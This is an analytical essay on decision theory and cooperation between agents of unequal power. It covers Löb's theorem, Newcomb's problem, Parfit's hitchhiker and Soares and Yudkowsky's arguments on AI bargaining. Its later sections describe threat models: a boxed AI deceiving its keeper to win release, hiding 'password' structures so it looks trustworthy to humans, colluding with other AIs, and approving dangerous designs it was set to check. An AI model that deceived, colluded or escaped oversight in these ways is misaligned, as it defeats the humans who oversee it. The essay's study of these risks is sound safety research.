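In the prisoner's dilemma, no contract ties civilization B's payoff to civilization A's. A knows that B can guarantee itself at least 1 by defecting, so A can forecast that B will get at least 1 if B is competent. But A can't work out its own payoff from this forecast, because three outcomes give B at least 1. A gets 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 if only B defects.

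### A successor whose actions are unknown

Suppose two agents share a goal because one is designing the other. The designer still has to approve a more capable successor without knowing what it will do, as Deep Blue's programmers did. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call reasoning about such a successor Vingean reflection. They were concerned with AI systems that improve themselves or build better ones.

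The designer cannot use the method that proves Zermelo's theorem, because working backwards from the final move requires calculating what the successor would do in every possible situation, which Vinge's principle rules out. Arbital describes the alternative as mentioning the successor's observations, thoughts and actions only inside quantifiers, such as "for every" and "there is". For example, "Every action it takes will have been shown safe" covers all the successor's actions without naming any, unlike an action forecast such as "It will sacrifice its queen on move 20".

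Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, built a formal model of this. Their agent has a fallback, such as doing nothing, and a clever component called the suggester, which it does not fully trust. The suggester proposes an action and supplies a formal proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof, takes the action if the proof is valid, and otherwise uses the fallback. As in Carroll's model, a known option sets the minimum expected utility, but here the agent doesn't have to assume that the suggester is competent or shares its goal, because it checks every proposal.

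Suppose the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a successor of the same design. The agent needs a proof that the successor will do at least as well as the agent's own fallback, whatever the successor observes. The natural argument is that the successor will either use its fallback or take an action it has proved to be at least as good. If it has found such a proof, the action really is at least as good as the fallback, so the successor is safe in both cases.

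The second case is a problem because the agent assumes that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same proof system, that system has to prove its own soundness.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem applies to any consistent or inconsistent proof system that can handle basic arithmetic and reason about its own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write this as

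□(□P → P) → □P

where □P means that P is provable. A system can therefore endorse its own reliability about a statement only if it can already prove the statement.

The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S is provable, then P is true."

1. Suppose S is provable. The system can then also prove that S is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical task. Together with S itself, this yields a proof of P. So if S is provable, P is provable.
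2. The system trusts itself about P, so if P is provable, P is true. Combining this with the first step, if S is provable, then P is true.
3. That is exactly what S asserts, so the system has now proved S.
4. It can therefore prove that S is provable, and P follows.

These steps work for any statement P, so a system that trusted itself about every statement could prove every statement, including 0 = 1. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, an agent using such a system could prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback, so it would accept any suggestion, however disastrous. An agent using a standard system that does not trust itself can't complete the argument for the successor, so it has to reject a replacement that uses the same proof system, even an obviously safe one. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle.

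Fallenstein and Soares use an example they call the procrastination paradox to argue that this problem isn't limited to agents that insist on formal proof. An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a good argument that the button will get pressed anyway. Since the button gets pressed in both cases, it concludes that waiting is fine. The later self reasons the same way, as does every self after that, so none of them ever presses the button.

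The agent fails because it trusts its later self's reasoning too much, which can happen even without formal logic. Fallenstein and Soares report that an early system using probabilities instead of proofs had almost the same problem. By contrast, an agent that uses ordinary set theory cannot prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. Any solution to the Löbian obstacle has to let the agent trust harmless successors without letting it put off pressing the button forever.

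### What the partial solutions achieve

The simplest remedy is to give each successor a weaker proof system than its predecessor's. System 0 is ordinary set theory. System 1 adds the assumption that whatever system 0 proves is true, system 2 adds the same assumption about system 1, and so on. An agent using system 7 can approve a successor using system 6. But after seven replacements, the latest successor is using system 0 and can't approve another in this way. It is also odd for a series of improving agents to rely on weaker and weaker logic.

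Another approach allows an unlimited series of successors. It uses an infinite sequence of proof systems in which each can rely on the next one's proofs, but only for statements that something holds at every step, where a computer can check each step. "At no time does the successor destroy the world" has this form if a computer can simulate the world. "The button will be pressed at some time" does not, because no finite number of checks could refute it. The approach also works for an agent that values later results less and less, because the total value of everything after a distant date then has a small upper bound.

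Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, put a principle of the form "if P is provable, then P" into HOL4, a program for constructing and checking proofs. This required assuming the existence of a large cardinal, a kind of infinity so large that the ordinary axioms of set theory can't prove it exists. The assumption lets the program build a model of its logic inside that same logic, and whatever the logic proves is true in the model. This shows that a working proof checker can carry out such reasoning, but trusting the logic still requires an assumption that goes beyond it.

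More recent work abandons proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They study agents that choose the action they would have wanted to commit to in advance, and ask when such an agent would have no reason to modify its later self.

An agent that chooses its entire policy at once gains nothing by modifying itself, provided that the results depend only on how it behaves. But this agent has already decided what to do in every situation, so it doesn't have to trust a later self whose actions it can't predict.

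An agent that decides one situation at a time comes closer to the original problem, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, it must choose a red or a green button twice, and can't remember its first choice when making the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that its other choice is red, it will choose red too, even though choosing green both times pays more.

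The first proof for this kind of agent assumes that such failures never happen. Demski and colleagues call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", because the agent would then trust its later decisions only by presuming they are good. They then replace it with narrower assumptions about how the agent evaluates pairs of its own choices, and describe the results as mathematical sketches.

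## What a cooperator needs to know about the other side

The agent with the red and green buttons had to estimate one probability, the chance that its other choice was red. Civilization A needs two before it can decide whether to cooperate with civilization B, because B's choice may vary with A's:

- p is the probability that B cooperates if A cooperates.
- q is the probability that B cooperates if A defects.

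With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, A can expect an average of 3p + 0(1 − p), or 3p, if it cooperates, and 5q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 4q, if it defects. Cooperation pays if 3p is greater than 1 + 4q, which is the same as

3p − 4q > 1

| p | q | A expects from cooperating | A expects from defecting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.6 | Defect |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.4 | Cooperate |
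| 5/7 | 2/7 | 2.14 | 2.14 | Neither |

In the first two rows, A is equally confident that B will cooperate if A does. But in the first row B will probably cooperate whatever A does, so A gains by defecting. In the second row, A would probably lose B's cooperation by defecting.

So A has to estimate both how likely B is to cooperate and how much B's choice varies with A's through reasoning or prediction, rather than physical influence. The difference p − q measures this dependence. The condition is equivalent to p − q > (1 + q)/3, so A needs a difference of more than 1/3 even if B never cooperates with a defector. If q is 1/2 or more, cooperating is never better than defecting, even when p is 1.

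The last row of the table is the break-even point for the symmetric case, in which a conditional cooperator judges A's choice correctly with probability p, whether A cooperates or defects. It cooperates with a defector only by mistake, so q = 1 − p. The condition then becomes 7p − 4 > 1, so p has to exceed 5/7, or about 71 percent.

A will rarely be sure what kind of agent B is. Suppose B is a conditional cooperator that never misreads A with probability c, an unconditional cooperator, which cooperates whatever A does, with probability u, and otherwise an agent that always defects. B then cooperates with probability p = c + u if A cooperates and q = u if A defects, so the condition for A to cooperate becomes 3c − u > 1. With c = 0.4 and u = 0.1, A can expect 1.5 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. If u rises to 0.3 while c stays at 0.4, A can expect 2.1 from cooperating and 2.2 from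 defecting. The rise in u makes B more likely to cooperate, and so makes defecting the better choice for A.

The philosopher Peter Danielson favours "reciprocal cooperation", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as cooperating only if the other player would cooperate in return and would otherwise defect. A reciprocal cooperator therefore exploits unconditional cooperators, whereas a conditional cooperator cooperates with them.

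### What B's strength leaves open

Suppose A knows only that B is a powerful optimizer, and forecasts that B will do well by its own goals. B gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if it exploits A, and at most 1 if A defects. Forecasting that B will get at least 3 is therefore the same as forecasting that A will cooperate. The forecast doesn't show how B will respond, so A can't work out p or q from it.

A higher forecast of B's payoff implies a worse outcome for A. If A cooperates and B cooperates with probability p, B's average payoff is 3p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 2p. Expecting B to average 4.8 in that case means p is only 0.1, and expecting B to get the most it can means p is 0. If A defects, B also does best by defecting, so q, the probability that B cooperates in that case, is 0 as well. An observer who assumes that B will get as much as possible, whichever choice A makes, must predict that B will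 always defect.

B can also be competent by cooperating conditionally. If A cooperates only with agents it recognizes as conditional cooperators, B can get 3 by being one, whereas an agent that always defects gets 1. But if A can't tell the two apart, it treats them the same, and a B that defects gets 5 instead of 3 whenever A cooperates. Which policy is better for B therefore depends on how well A can read B, and B's strength is no evidence of that.

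The symmetry argument for acausal trade was that both agents would defect if either did, so the best program is one that cooperates. This assumes that the two choices will match. If A already knew they would, it would know that p is 1 and q is 0, and it wouldn't need the argument.

### A predictor whose goal is to match the choice

In Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised, an outcome forecast does supply both probabilities. The chooser may take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

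The chooser trusts the predictor because of its track record. In the version Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, the predictor has often been right about the chooser's decisions, and about other people's decisions in the same situation. The chooser doesn't have to know how the predictor works.

Before deciding, the chooser can't tell whether the million is in the box, but can forecast that the box's contents will match their choice, much as a spectator can forecast that Kasparov will win. Both forecasts rely on a known goal and known competence. The predictor's goal, unlike Kasparov's, is to match its action to the other party's. Suppose the predictor is right with probability a about either kind of chooser. The box is then full with probability a for someone who takes one box, and with probability 1 − a for someone who takes both.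 These probabilities are p and q if we treat taking one box as the chooser's cooperation and filling the box as the predictor's.

The average winnings are:

- One box: 1,000,000a
- Both boxes: 1,001,000(1 − a) + 1,000a = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000a

Taking one box pays more on average if 2,000,000a > 1,001,000, so the predictor's accuracy, a, has to exceed 50.05 percent. At 99 percent accuracy, taking one box pays $990,000 on average and taking both pays $11,000.

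Many readers of *Scientific American* did this calculation after the magazine published the problem in 1973. The following year, Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* included Nozick's comments on the first 148 letters that tried to resolve it. Of the letter writers, 89 would take one box, 37 would take both, and the rest proposed cheating or thought the problem made no sense.

An overall accuracy above 50.05 percent is not enough, however, if the predictor is better at predicting one kind of chooser than the other. A machine that always filled the box would have been right about 89 of the 126 readers who picked a side, or 71 percent. But it would fill the box for everyone, so every reader should take both boxes. To estimate p and q from a record, a chooser has to look separately at the people who took one box and the people who took both.

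*Scientific American*'s readers favoured taking one box, but a predictor can also be biased towards predicting that people will take both. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) points out that a predictor's accuracy may be below one half for one choice even when its average accuracy across the two choices is above one half. Suppose it puts $1 million in the box for one in a hundred people who take only that box, and never for people who take both. People who take one box nearly always find it empty, but they average $10,000, while people who take both get $1,000.

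The required dependence is small because the million is worth a thousand times what the chooser gives up. If Bill and Rose each value the other's cap at k times their own, exchanging caps is worthwhile when p − q > 1/k. The difference between p and q had to exceed 1/3 in the earlier example, where k was 3, but only has to exceed 0.001 in Newcomb's problem, where k is 1,000. If an exchange multiplies value by ten, the two sides in the symmetric case need to read each other correctly just over 55 percent of the time. Two civilizations with very different resources might therefore be able to trade even if their choices depend on each other only slightly.

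### Prisoners as each other's predictors

Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, described the prisoner's dilemma as a symmetrical version of Newcomb's problem in which both players' choices are assumed to be predictable. The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two are the same problem. He imagined two prisoners who can each take $1,000 or leave it, and who each also get $1 million if the other leaves the $1,000. For each prisoner, the other's choice serves as the prediction.

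Lewis argues that the million need only depend on a process that could have served as the basis for a prediction, whether or not anyone makes one. The best such process would be to put a replica of the chooser in the same situation and see what it does. Another person in the same situation is also a replica, though usually a poor one. With these prizes, the calculation favours leaving the thousand even if the replica's choice agrees with the chooser's only slightly more than half the time.

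According to *When to take one box, when to take two*, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objected in 2018 that a player in the prisoner's dilemma by definition doesn't know what the other will choose, so the other's choice can't provide the dependence that Newcomb's problem needs. But a player can believe that the two choices will probably match without knowing what either will be. If the definition rules out that belief too, Lewis's prisoners are playing a different game with the same payoffs and the same decision to make.

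The comparison hides a difference that matters for estimating p and q. Newcomb's predictor is trying to match the chooser, so its competence is evidence that it will. A fellow prisoner is trying to get money, and being good at that doesn't make their choice match anyone else's. Lewis's prisoner therefore has to rely on the two prisoners being alike, which civilizations A and B can't do because they aren't alike.

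If A knew that B was trying to be a conditional cooperator, A could reason like the chooser in Newcomb's problem. B's strength would then help A, because a stronger B would probably predict A's choice more accurately. But A would need evidence of B's intention beyond its strength and its desire for paperclips, since B could get paperclips either by matching A's choice or by exploiting A.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

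In an exchange, the stronger party may be the one predicting the weaker party's choice. Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver and promises her a large reward if she takes him home, where he keeps his money. He is "transparent", meaning that a blush or his tone of voice gives away any lie, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once home, he would be worse off if he paid her. He knows he would break the promise, so she knows it too, and he spends the night in the desert.

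Deciding to keep the promise would get him home, but according to Parfit, he can't decide to do something he knows he won't do. He would have to be a different kind of person, one who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, make the hitchhiker's situation a matter of life and death. The hitchhiker values survival at $1,000,000, the driver wants $1,000, and she detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Now p is the chance of a ride for someone who would pay on arrival, and q is the chance for someone who would refuse. The average results are:

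- Would pay: 0.99 × 999,000 = $989,010
- Would refuse: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,000

The two would do equally well at an accuracy of about 50.03 percent. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* makes the driver Paul Ekman, a psychologist who has spent his life studying facial expressions, but adds that a driver who is only fairly good at reading faces would also raise the problem.

The hitchhiker needs to know that the driver can read them and wants the money, but doesn't have to be able to read the driver. The driver needs only one probability, the chance that the hitchhiker will pay after getting the ride. If the detour costs her $100, she should offer the ride whenever that chance is above 10 percent.

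The philosopher David Hume described two farmers in a similar position, except that neither could see into the other's mind. One farmer's corn is ripe today and the other's will be ripe tomorrow. Each could use the other's help, but whoever helps first can't count on getting help back, so they work alone and both lose their harvests. If the farmer whose corn ripened first had been as transparent as Parfit, and disposed to return the favour, the other could have helped safely.

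Someone who would keep their word therefore benefits when others can tell what they intend. Parfit adds that a person would benefit even more from seeming trustworthy while secretly breaking some promises, if they could get away with it.

Even if a much stronger civilization B can read civilization A, this helps A only if B already has some reason to reward cooperation. The driver has a reason to respond to what she reads, because she gains $900 by driving someone who will pay and loses $100 by driving someone who won't. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, B does better by defecting if it sees that A will cooperate.

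### Three meanings of "if"

 Decision theorists disagree about what "if" means in the definitions of p and q, and their answers lead to different values.

*Causal decision theory* considers only what A's choice would cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that cooperating with a psychological twin is good evidence that the twin will cooperate, but doesn't cause it to. A can't affect B either, so B's chance of cooperating is the same whatever A does. If p and q are both x, A expects 3x from cooperating and 1 + 4x from defecting, so defecting always has the higher expected payoff.

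*Evidential decision theory* uses ordinary conditional probabilities. To find p, A supposes it has learned that it cooperates, and asks how likely B would then be to cooperate. This probability may differ from q even though A has no influence on B.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose *functional decision theory*, which treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. An agent using this theory asks what else would be different if that function had a different output. If two calculators on opposite sides of the world both work out 6288 + 1048, their answers match because they do the same sum, even though neither affects the other. If both happen to be pink, painting one green would not change the other. The agent takes account of connections like the shared sum and ignores coincidences like the shared colour.

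The theories also disagree about an imaginary case in which smoking doesn't cause cancer. Some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking. They nearly always get cancer, and people without the lesion rarely do. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. In the table below, p is the chance that someone who gives up the $1,000 gets the million-dollar benefit, and q is the chance for someone who doesn't give it up.

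| | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | p = q | p = 0.99, q = 0.01 | p = 0.99, q = 0.01 |
| Smoking and the lesion | p = q | p well above q | p = q |
| Hitchhiker, already in town | p = q = 1 | p = q = 1 | p = 0.99, q = 0.01 |

Whenever p equals q, the theory recommends keeping the $1,000. A hitchhiker who follows evidential decision theory would refuse to pay once in town, because they would already know they got the ride. The driver can foresee this, so the hitchhiker never reaches town. A hitchhiker who follows functional decision theory still considers what the driver would have done if the hitchhiker's decision function had produced a refusal.

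### Why a causal decision theorist still defects

A causal decision theorist can agree that people who take one box usually end up rich, and that B's choice will probably match A's. But they reject using these facts to compare the two options.

Nozick defended this view with an example in Gardner's column. A man doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of them had a gene that kills people in their thirties and also inclines them to scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing an academic career would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick thought it would be "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, because the choice can't change who his father is. A causal decision theorist says that, in the same way, taking one box can't put a million dollars in it.

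Lewis would take the thousand no matter how certain he was that the other prisoner would choose as he did. His choice doesn't affect whether he gets the million, so taking the thousand leaves him $1,000 better off either way. Someone who reasons like this would not cooperate, however accurately they could predict B.

The obvious objection to taking both boxes is that people who do so predictably end up poorer. Causal decision theorists reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational choices. Some add that a rational person who expected to face the problem would try to become someone who takes one box, even though taking one box would still be irrational. Parfit thinks it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. His example is a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that a robber's threats against his family no longer work.

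Preparing in this way can help because the predictor examines the chooser afterwards, so the chooser's new disposition changes the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a causal decision theorist would gladly sign a binding promise to take one box if they could do so before the prediction. Civilization A has no such opportunity because nothing it does can affect B, however early it acts. Causal decision theory therefore gives it no more reason to commit to cooperating than to cooperate.

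### Problems for the other two theories

The lesion case is the standard objection to evidential decision theory, which seems to imply that people should give up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news. Some of its defenders answer with the tickle defence. A person who already feels the urge to smoke has learned what the urge reveals about the lesion, so they learn nothing more about it by smoking. That makes p equal to q, and they can smoke. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the same defence can lead to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

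Evidential decision theory also requires A to be unsure of its own choice. If A is certain that it will cooperate, the probability that B cooperates given that A defects is undefined, because A considers its own defection impossible. A then has no value of q to compare with p. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an evidential decision theorist who is certain of taking both boxes will therefore take both, regardless of what they know about the predictor.

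Functional decision theory avoids these results, but it requires A to imagine that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have. This is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were 7337. Yudkowsky and Soares think people manage such reasoning well enough in practice, for instance when they consider how someone else will predict them. They admit they have no satisfactory general account of it.

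Under this theory, A should also defect if B would cooperate with anyone or takes no account of how A reasons, because p then equals q. A also has to consider which decision theory B follows, because a causal decision theorist will defect even if it is extremely capable and predicts A perfectly.

For exact twins, p is 1 and q is 0, since both run the same function. Two civilizations that reason in partly similar ways fall between twins and strangers. An agent using functional decision theory needs a map of which facts depend on the output of A's decision function to calculate p and q for them. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has this map, and say that working out how to construct one is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

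## When only the stronger side can read the other

Suppose civilization B can work out exactly what civilization A will do, while A's judgment of B is sometimes wrong. A cooperates when it judges that B cooperates, and otherwise defects. A's reading accuracy, r, is the probability that it judges correctly. For simplicity, r is the same whether B cooperates or defects. B knows all this and chooses whichever action gives it the better outcome.

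If B cooperates, A notices with probability r and cooperates too, which gives B 3. Otherwise A defects by mistake and B gets 0. If B defects, A notices with probability r and B gets 1. Otherwise A cooperates and B gets 5. B's average payoffs are:

- Cooperating: 3r + 0(1 − r) = 3r
- Defecting: 1r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r

Cooperating pays more if 7r > 5, so r has to exceed 5/7, or about 71 percent.

| A's accuracy | B gets by cooperating | B gets by defecting | B's choice | A's average |
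|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 | Defect | 0.5 |
| 70% | 2.1 | 2.2 | Defect | 0.7 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 1.8 | Cooperate | 3.4 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 1.0 | Cooperate | 3.0 |

The threshold of 5/7 also appeared in the symmetric case, where A needed B to read it that well. Here B reads A perfectly and still defects if A reads B poorly. Making B stronger doesn't help, and it may hurt if it makes B harder to read. In the first two rows, A would do better to ignore its judgement and always defect, which would give it 1.

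Now suppose A has only an outcome forecast, such as "B will end up with many paperclips". The forecast is the same for a faithful B and a treacherous one, so A can't use it to tell them apart. Whether A trusts both or neither, it is right about only one of them, for an average accuracy of one half. If A cooperates with probability x whatever B does, B gets 1 + x more by defecting than by cooperating, so B's gain from betrayal grows as A becomes more trusting.

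### Release on a guess

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on functional decision theory, similarly argued in 2022 that a superintelligent AI with no interest in human welfare would cooperate only when doing so got it more of what it wanted, and that in a prisoner's dilemma it would defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. He was answering people who hoped that such an AI would leave humanity a few stars or galaxies because good decision theory recommends cooperation.

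His main example is an AI that wants only paperclips. A person keeps it in a box and has the key. The AI promises that, once free, it will use half the universe for things humans value. The person looks through its code without really understanding it and guesses a 50 percent chance that it will keep the promise. The person then opens the box, because that chance would be worth a quarter of the universe on average, which sounds better than waiting for some other developer to release an AI that promises nothing.

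Soares expects this person to get nothing. The person can't tell an honest AI from one that intends to cheat, and so would have made the same guess about either. Once the AI controls the universe, it can work out that intending to cheat would not have kept it in the box. Keeping the promise would therefore mean giving up half the universe for nothing. The 50 percent estimate was wrong from the start, because a person who acts on such an estimate gives the AI no reason to keep its promise.

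The AI is in the position of Parfit's hitchhiker, but with a driver who can't tell whether it will keep its promise. Even a driver who could predict it perfectly would get nothing from an AI that follows causal decision theory, since such an AI would never keep its promise after its release.

The required accuracy depends on how much the person asks for. Suppose the person demands a share s of the universe, and releases a faithful AI with probability h and a treacherous one with probability f. The faithful AI gets h(1 − s) on average and the treacherous one gets f, so keeping the promise pays if

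h(1 − s) > f

To get half the universe, the person must be more than twice as likely to release a faithful AI as a treacherous one. If the person judges both kinds with the same accuracy, that accuracy must be above 2/3. To get 1 percent of the universe, the person only needs an accuracy above about 50.3 percent.

Soares doubts that matters would get this far. He thinks a superintelligence would manipulate the person or break out. In practice, he thinks, some organization would make the decision and release the AI because its competitors were close behind. Even a person who could resist manipulation and control the release would have to check how large a share the AI meant to give and whether it had understood what humans want. He imagines someone who wants only diamonds and defines them as carbon atoms bound in a tetrahedral pattern. Even that definition leaves the AI a lot to guess, and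 human values are much harder to define than diamonds. He concludes that anyone able to check all this could more easily build an AI that benefits humans without a bargain.

One commenter pointed out that the next AI in line could undercut the human. Suppose the boxed AI wants paperclips, the AI that another developer will release next wants staples, and the human demands half the universe. The first AI could instead reach an understanding with the second, in which the first refuses the human's terms and the second gets out. The universe would then end up three-quarters paperclips instead of half, and one-quarter staples instead of none. Whatever share the human demands, the two AIs can find a split that is better for both.

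### Honest in front of mechanics

An AI that would keep its promise has a reason to make itself easy to read, since that may get it out of the box. An AI that would break its promise has a stronger reason to look easy to read, since it would get the whole universe instead of half. The person therefore learns nothing from an argument for release that a treacherous AI could also make.

Yudkowsky and Soares develop this point in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a laboratory and its AI, both of which know that a reckless developer is two months away from building a superintelligence that would destroy them. Both would gain from a deal in which the laboratory lets its own AI grow powerful and the AI later shares the universe. The AI might be able to bind itself to the deal. But the humans can't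 distinguish an AI that has done so from one that will later decide its commitment was foolish, so the deal fails even if the AI is sincere.

The supplement compares this to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. A buyer who is more than 80 percent sure the car works should apparently buy it. But if the salesmen can see that the buyer knows nothing about cars, they will bring out the broken ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would resemble a salesman who is honest with mechanics and cheats everyone else.

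The AI could offer the humans tools for reading its mind, but they would have no way to check the tools. The AI might also be sincere but mistaken about what it will want when it is much smarter. If Anyone Builds It compares this to adults not feeling bound by promises they made at age four, but warns against taking the analogy too far. Yudkowsky and Soares also think an AI is unlikely to value promise-keeping for its own sake, as many people do. If they are wrong about that, the AI's payoffs differ from those in the calculation above, and it might keep its promise to someone who cannot read it.

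In 2022 Soares described how an AI could make itself readable to strong partners and unreadable to weak ones. It adds complicated parts to its mind that make it cooperate only with agents that understand it well enough to find a hidden password. A human sees that most of the design looks trustworthy and accepts a few obscure parts. An alien superintelligence reads the same design, finds the password and states it, so the AI cooperates with the alien and cheats the human. Soares acknowledged that the extra complexity might scare off some partners who could otherwise have read the AI, and he did not know how much would be worth adding.

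Yudkowsky had stated the general claim earlier that year in *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he and Soares work. He wrote that humans can't take part in coordination among superintelligences because they can't reason reliably about the superintelligences' code. If humanity shared the world with twenty superintelligences that all had different goals, he would expect the twenty to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

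He also thought this would defeat plans to make AIs police each other. Suppose humans have one AI check another's designs for tiny machines, not knowing that the checker's goal is to make paperclips and the designer's is to make staples. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has a reason to approve a dangerous design, even though the two AIs never discussed it.

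Yudkowsky once seemed more hopeful. A commenter on Soares's argument recalled a discussion about fifteen years earlier in which Yudkowsky had argued that smart players would cooperate with less smart ones, because the less smart players would otherwise foresee defection and defect too. Yudkowsky replied that he had been thinking of players who had one small limitation but could still simulate others faithfully, and that he hadn't realized the discussion was about humans. The commenter then quoted a passage in which Yudkowsky seemed to be discussing a human player.

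The two positions are consistent if the cases differ in how accurately the weaker player can read the stronger one. A player who is weak in every other way could still get cooperation just by reliably judging whether the other side will cooperate. *AGI Ruin* assumes that nobody can judge this about a superintelligence without understanding most of how it thinks. That is plausible for the AI systems Yudkowsky has in mind, but it doesn't follow from their being smarter.

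### Partners who punish exploitation

A person who releases every AI is an unconditional cooperator, like the rock. Soares described a case in which even a purely self-interested agent should cooperate with the rock. In this case, 10 percent of the partners the agent may meet are unconditional cooperators. The other 90 percent cooperate only with agents that would cooperate both with them and with an unconditional cooperator.

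An agent that cooperates with everyone gets 3 every time. An agent that exploits unconditional cooperators gets 5 from them, but the others see that it does this and defect, so it defects too and gets 1. Its average is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. Cooperating with the rock therefore more than doubles an agent's average payoff, even though defecting against the rock brings no punishment from it.

The agent gains 2 by exploiting an unconditional cooperator and loses 2 whenever a partner punishes it for this. If every meeting has the same stakes, the agent gains overall from exploitation only when unconditional cooperators make up more than half the partners. If the stakes differ, the result depends on whether the total stakes are larger with the unconditional cooperators or with the punishers.

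Soares uses this to argue that the case is unrealistic. A humanity that releases an AI on a guess gives up everything it could have reached, and he doubts that all the alien civilizations who might object could offer the AI as much as half of that. He also sees no reason to expect many of them to object. He thinks an unconditional cooperator should stop cooperating unconditionally.

A commenter questioned the first point. If an AI mostly wants things that others can supply while giving up little, its trade with them might be worth many times what it could take from humanity. Nobody knows enough about such AIs' goals to rule this out, and Soares's estimate is a guess too. The second point is harder to answer, because the partners would have to share a norm of protecting strangers who don't protect themselves.

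### Asking for a single star

Several readers thought Soares had shown that humans wouldn't get half the universe, but not that they wouldn't get a tiny part of it. One thought it fairly likely that an AI with no interest in humans would still spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on the preferences of people now alive, but warned that it might kill hundreds of millions while taking over. The commenter who described the deal between the paperclip and staple AIs also thought small bargains would work if the AI were in a secure box and the people dealing with it could understand it and couldn't be manipulated.

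The inequality h(1 − s) > f is easier to satisfy when the request is small. Soares puts a star system at about 10^−24 of the resources in the reachable universe. The AI would therefore gain by giving one up if being faithful raised its chance of release by more than about one part in 10^24. It seems strange to be certain that the person's decision did not depend on the AI's intentions even that slightly.

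Soares thinks a superintelligence could be that certain. He compares the evidence it would need to the outcome of about 75 coin tosses, which seems feasible for a mind willing to use a star's worth of resources to study humans. It could scan the person's brain and examine how the decision was made. If it found that the person had never looked at the relevant part of its code, it could conclude that treachery would have made no difference.

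People might well be more likely to release safe AIs than dangerous ones on average, but Soares says this doesn't help, because the AI's decision depends on whether the person would have kept this particular AI in the box if its code had led it to cheat. Like the car salesman, it can keep its bargain with the people who looked in the right place and cheat the rest. He allows that some AIs might care very little about their last star, for instance if their only goal was to protect a reward signal. Those would be easier to bargain with, though he still guesses that humanity would get nothing.

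### An AI that may be in a simulation

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposed a way to make an AI unsure whether it is in a simulation. Suppose humanity somewhere builds a superintelligence that shares its values, and eventually controls a large part of the universe. Humanity could then run many simulations of societies that are about to build a superintelligence. If an AI takes over a simulated world but leaves the humans on Earth alive and free, and changes its own code so that it will never harm them, the simulators give it ten real planets. Otherwise, they give it at most a server to run on.

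An AI that has just taken over our world would have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. Sparing Earth would lose it one planet if the world is real and gain it ten if the world is a simulation. If it wants as many paperclips as possible and thinks it is in such a simulation with probability s, it should spare Earth when 10s > 1 − s, or when s is greater than 1/11 (about 9 percent). The AI must change its code to commit itself to sparing Earth before it becomes smart enough to find out which world it is in. It can then conquer the rest of the universe, but it will still leave Earth alone.

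The simulators, with superintelligent help, check what the AI does and whether its new code will last. They read the AI with accuracy close to 1. The bargainer is therefore a strong agent, which rewards the AI for sparing weak agents who resemble the strong agent's ancestors. The proposal doesn't show that a weak agent can bargain with a strong one.

Matolcsi lists several ways the plan could fail. The AI might detect the simulation, think of too many other possible simulators with different wishes, or not take the idea seriously. It might kill many people in a hurried takeover. If sparing Earth slowed the AI's expansion, the AI could lose much more than one planet. He estimates that a year's delay would reduce the reachable resources by at most one part in 100 million, and thinks that enough people would be willing to give up that much.

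Wei Dai, who has long written about decision theory, doubted that anyone today could commit future people to paying. He argued that someone who vowed as a child to spend all their future money on comic books would ignore the vow as an adult. Matolcsi replied that the adult would probably keep a vow to spend one part in 100 million of the money on action figures, which is closer to what Matolcsi is asking for.

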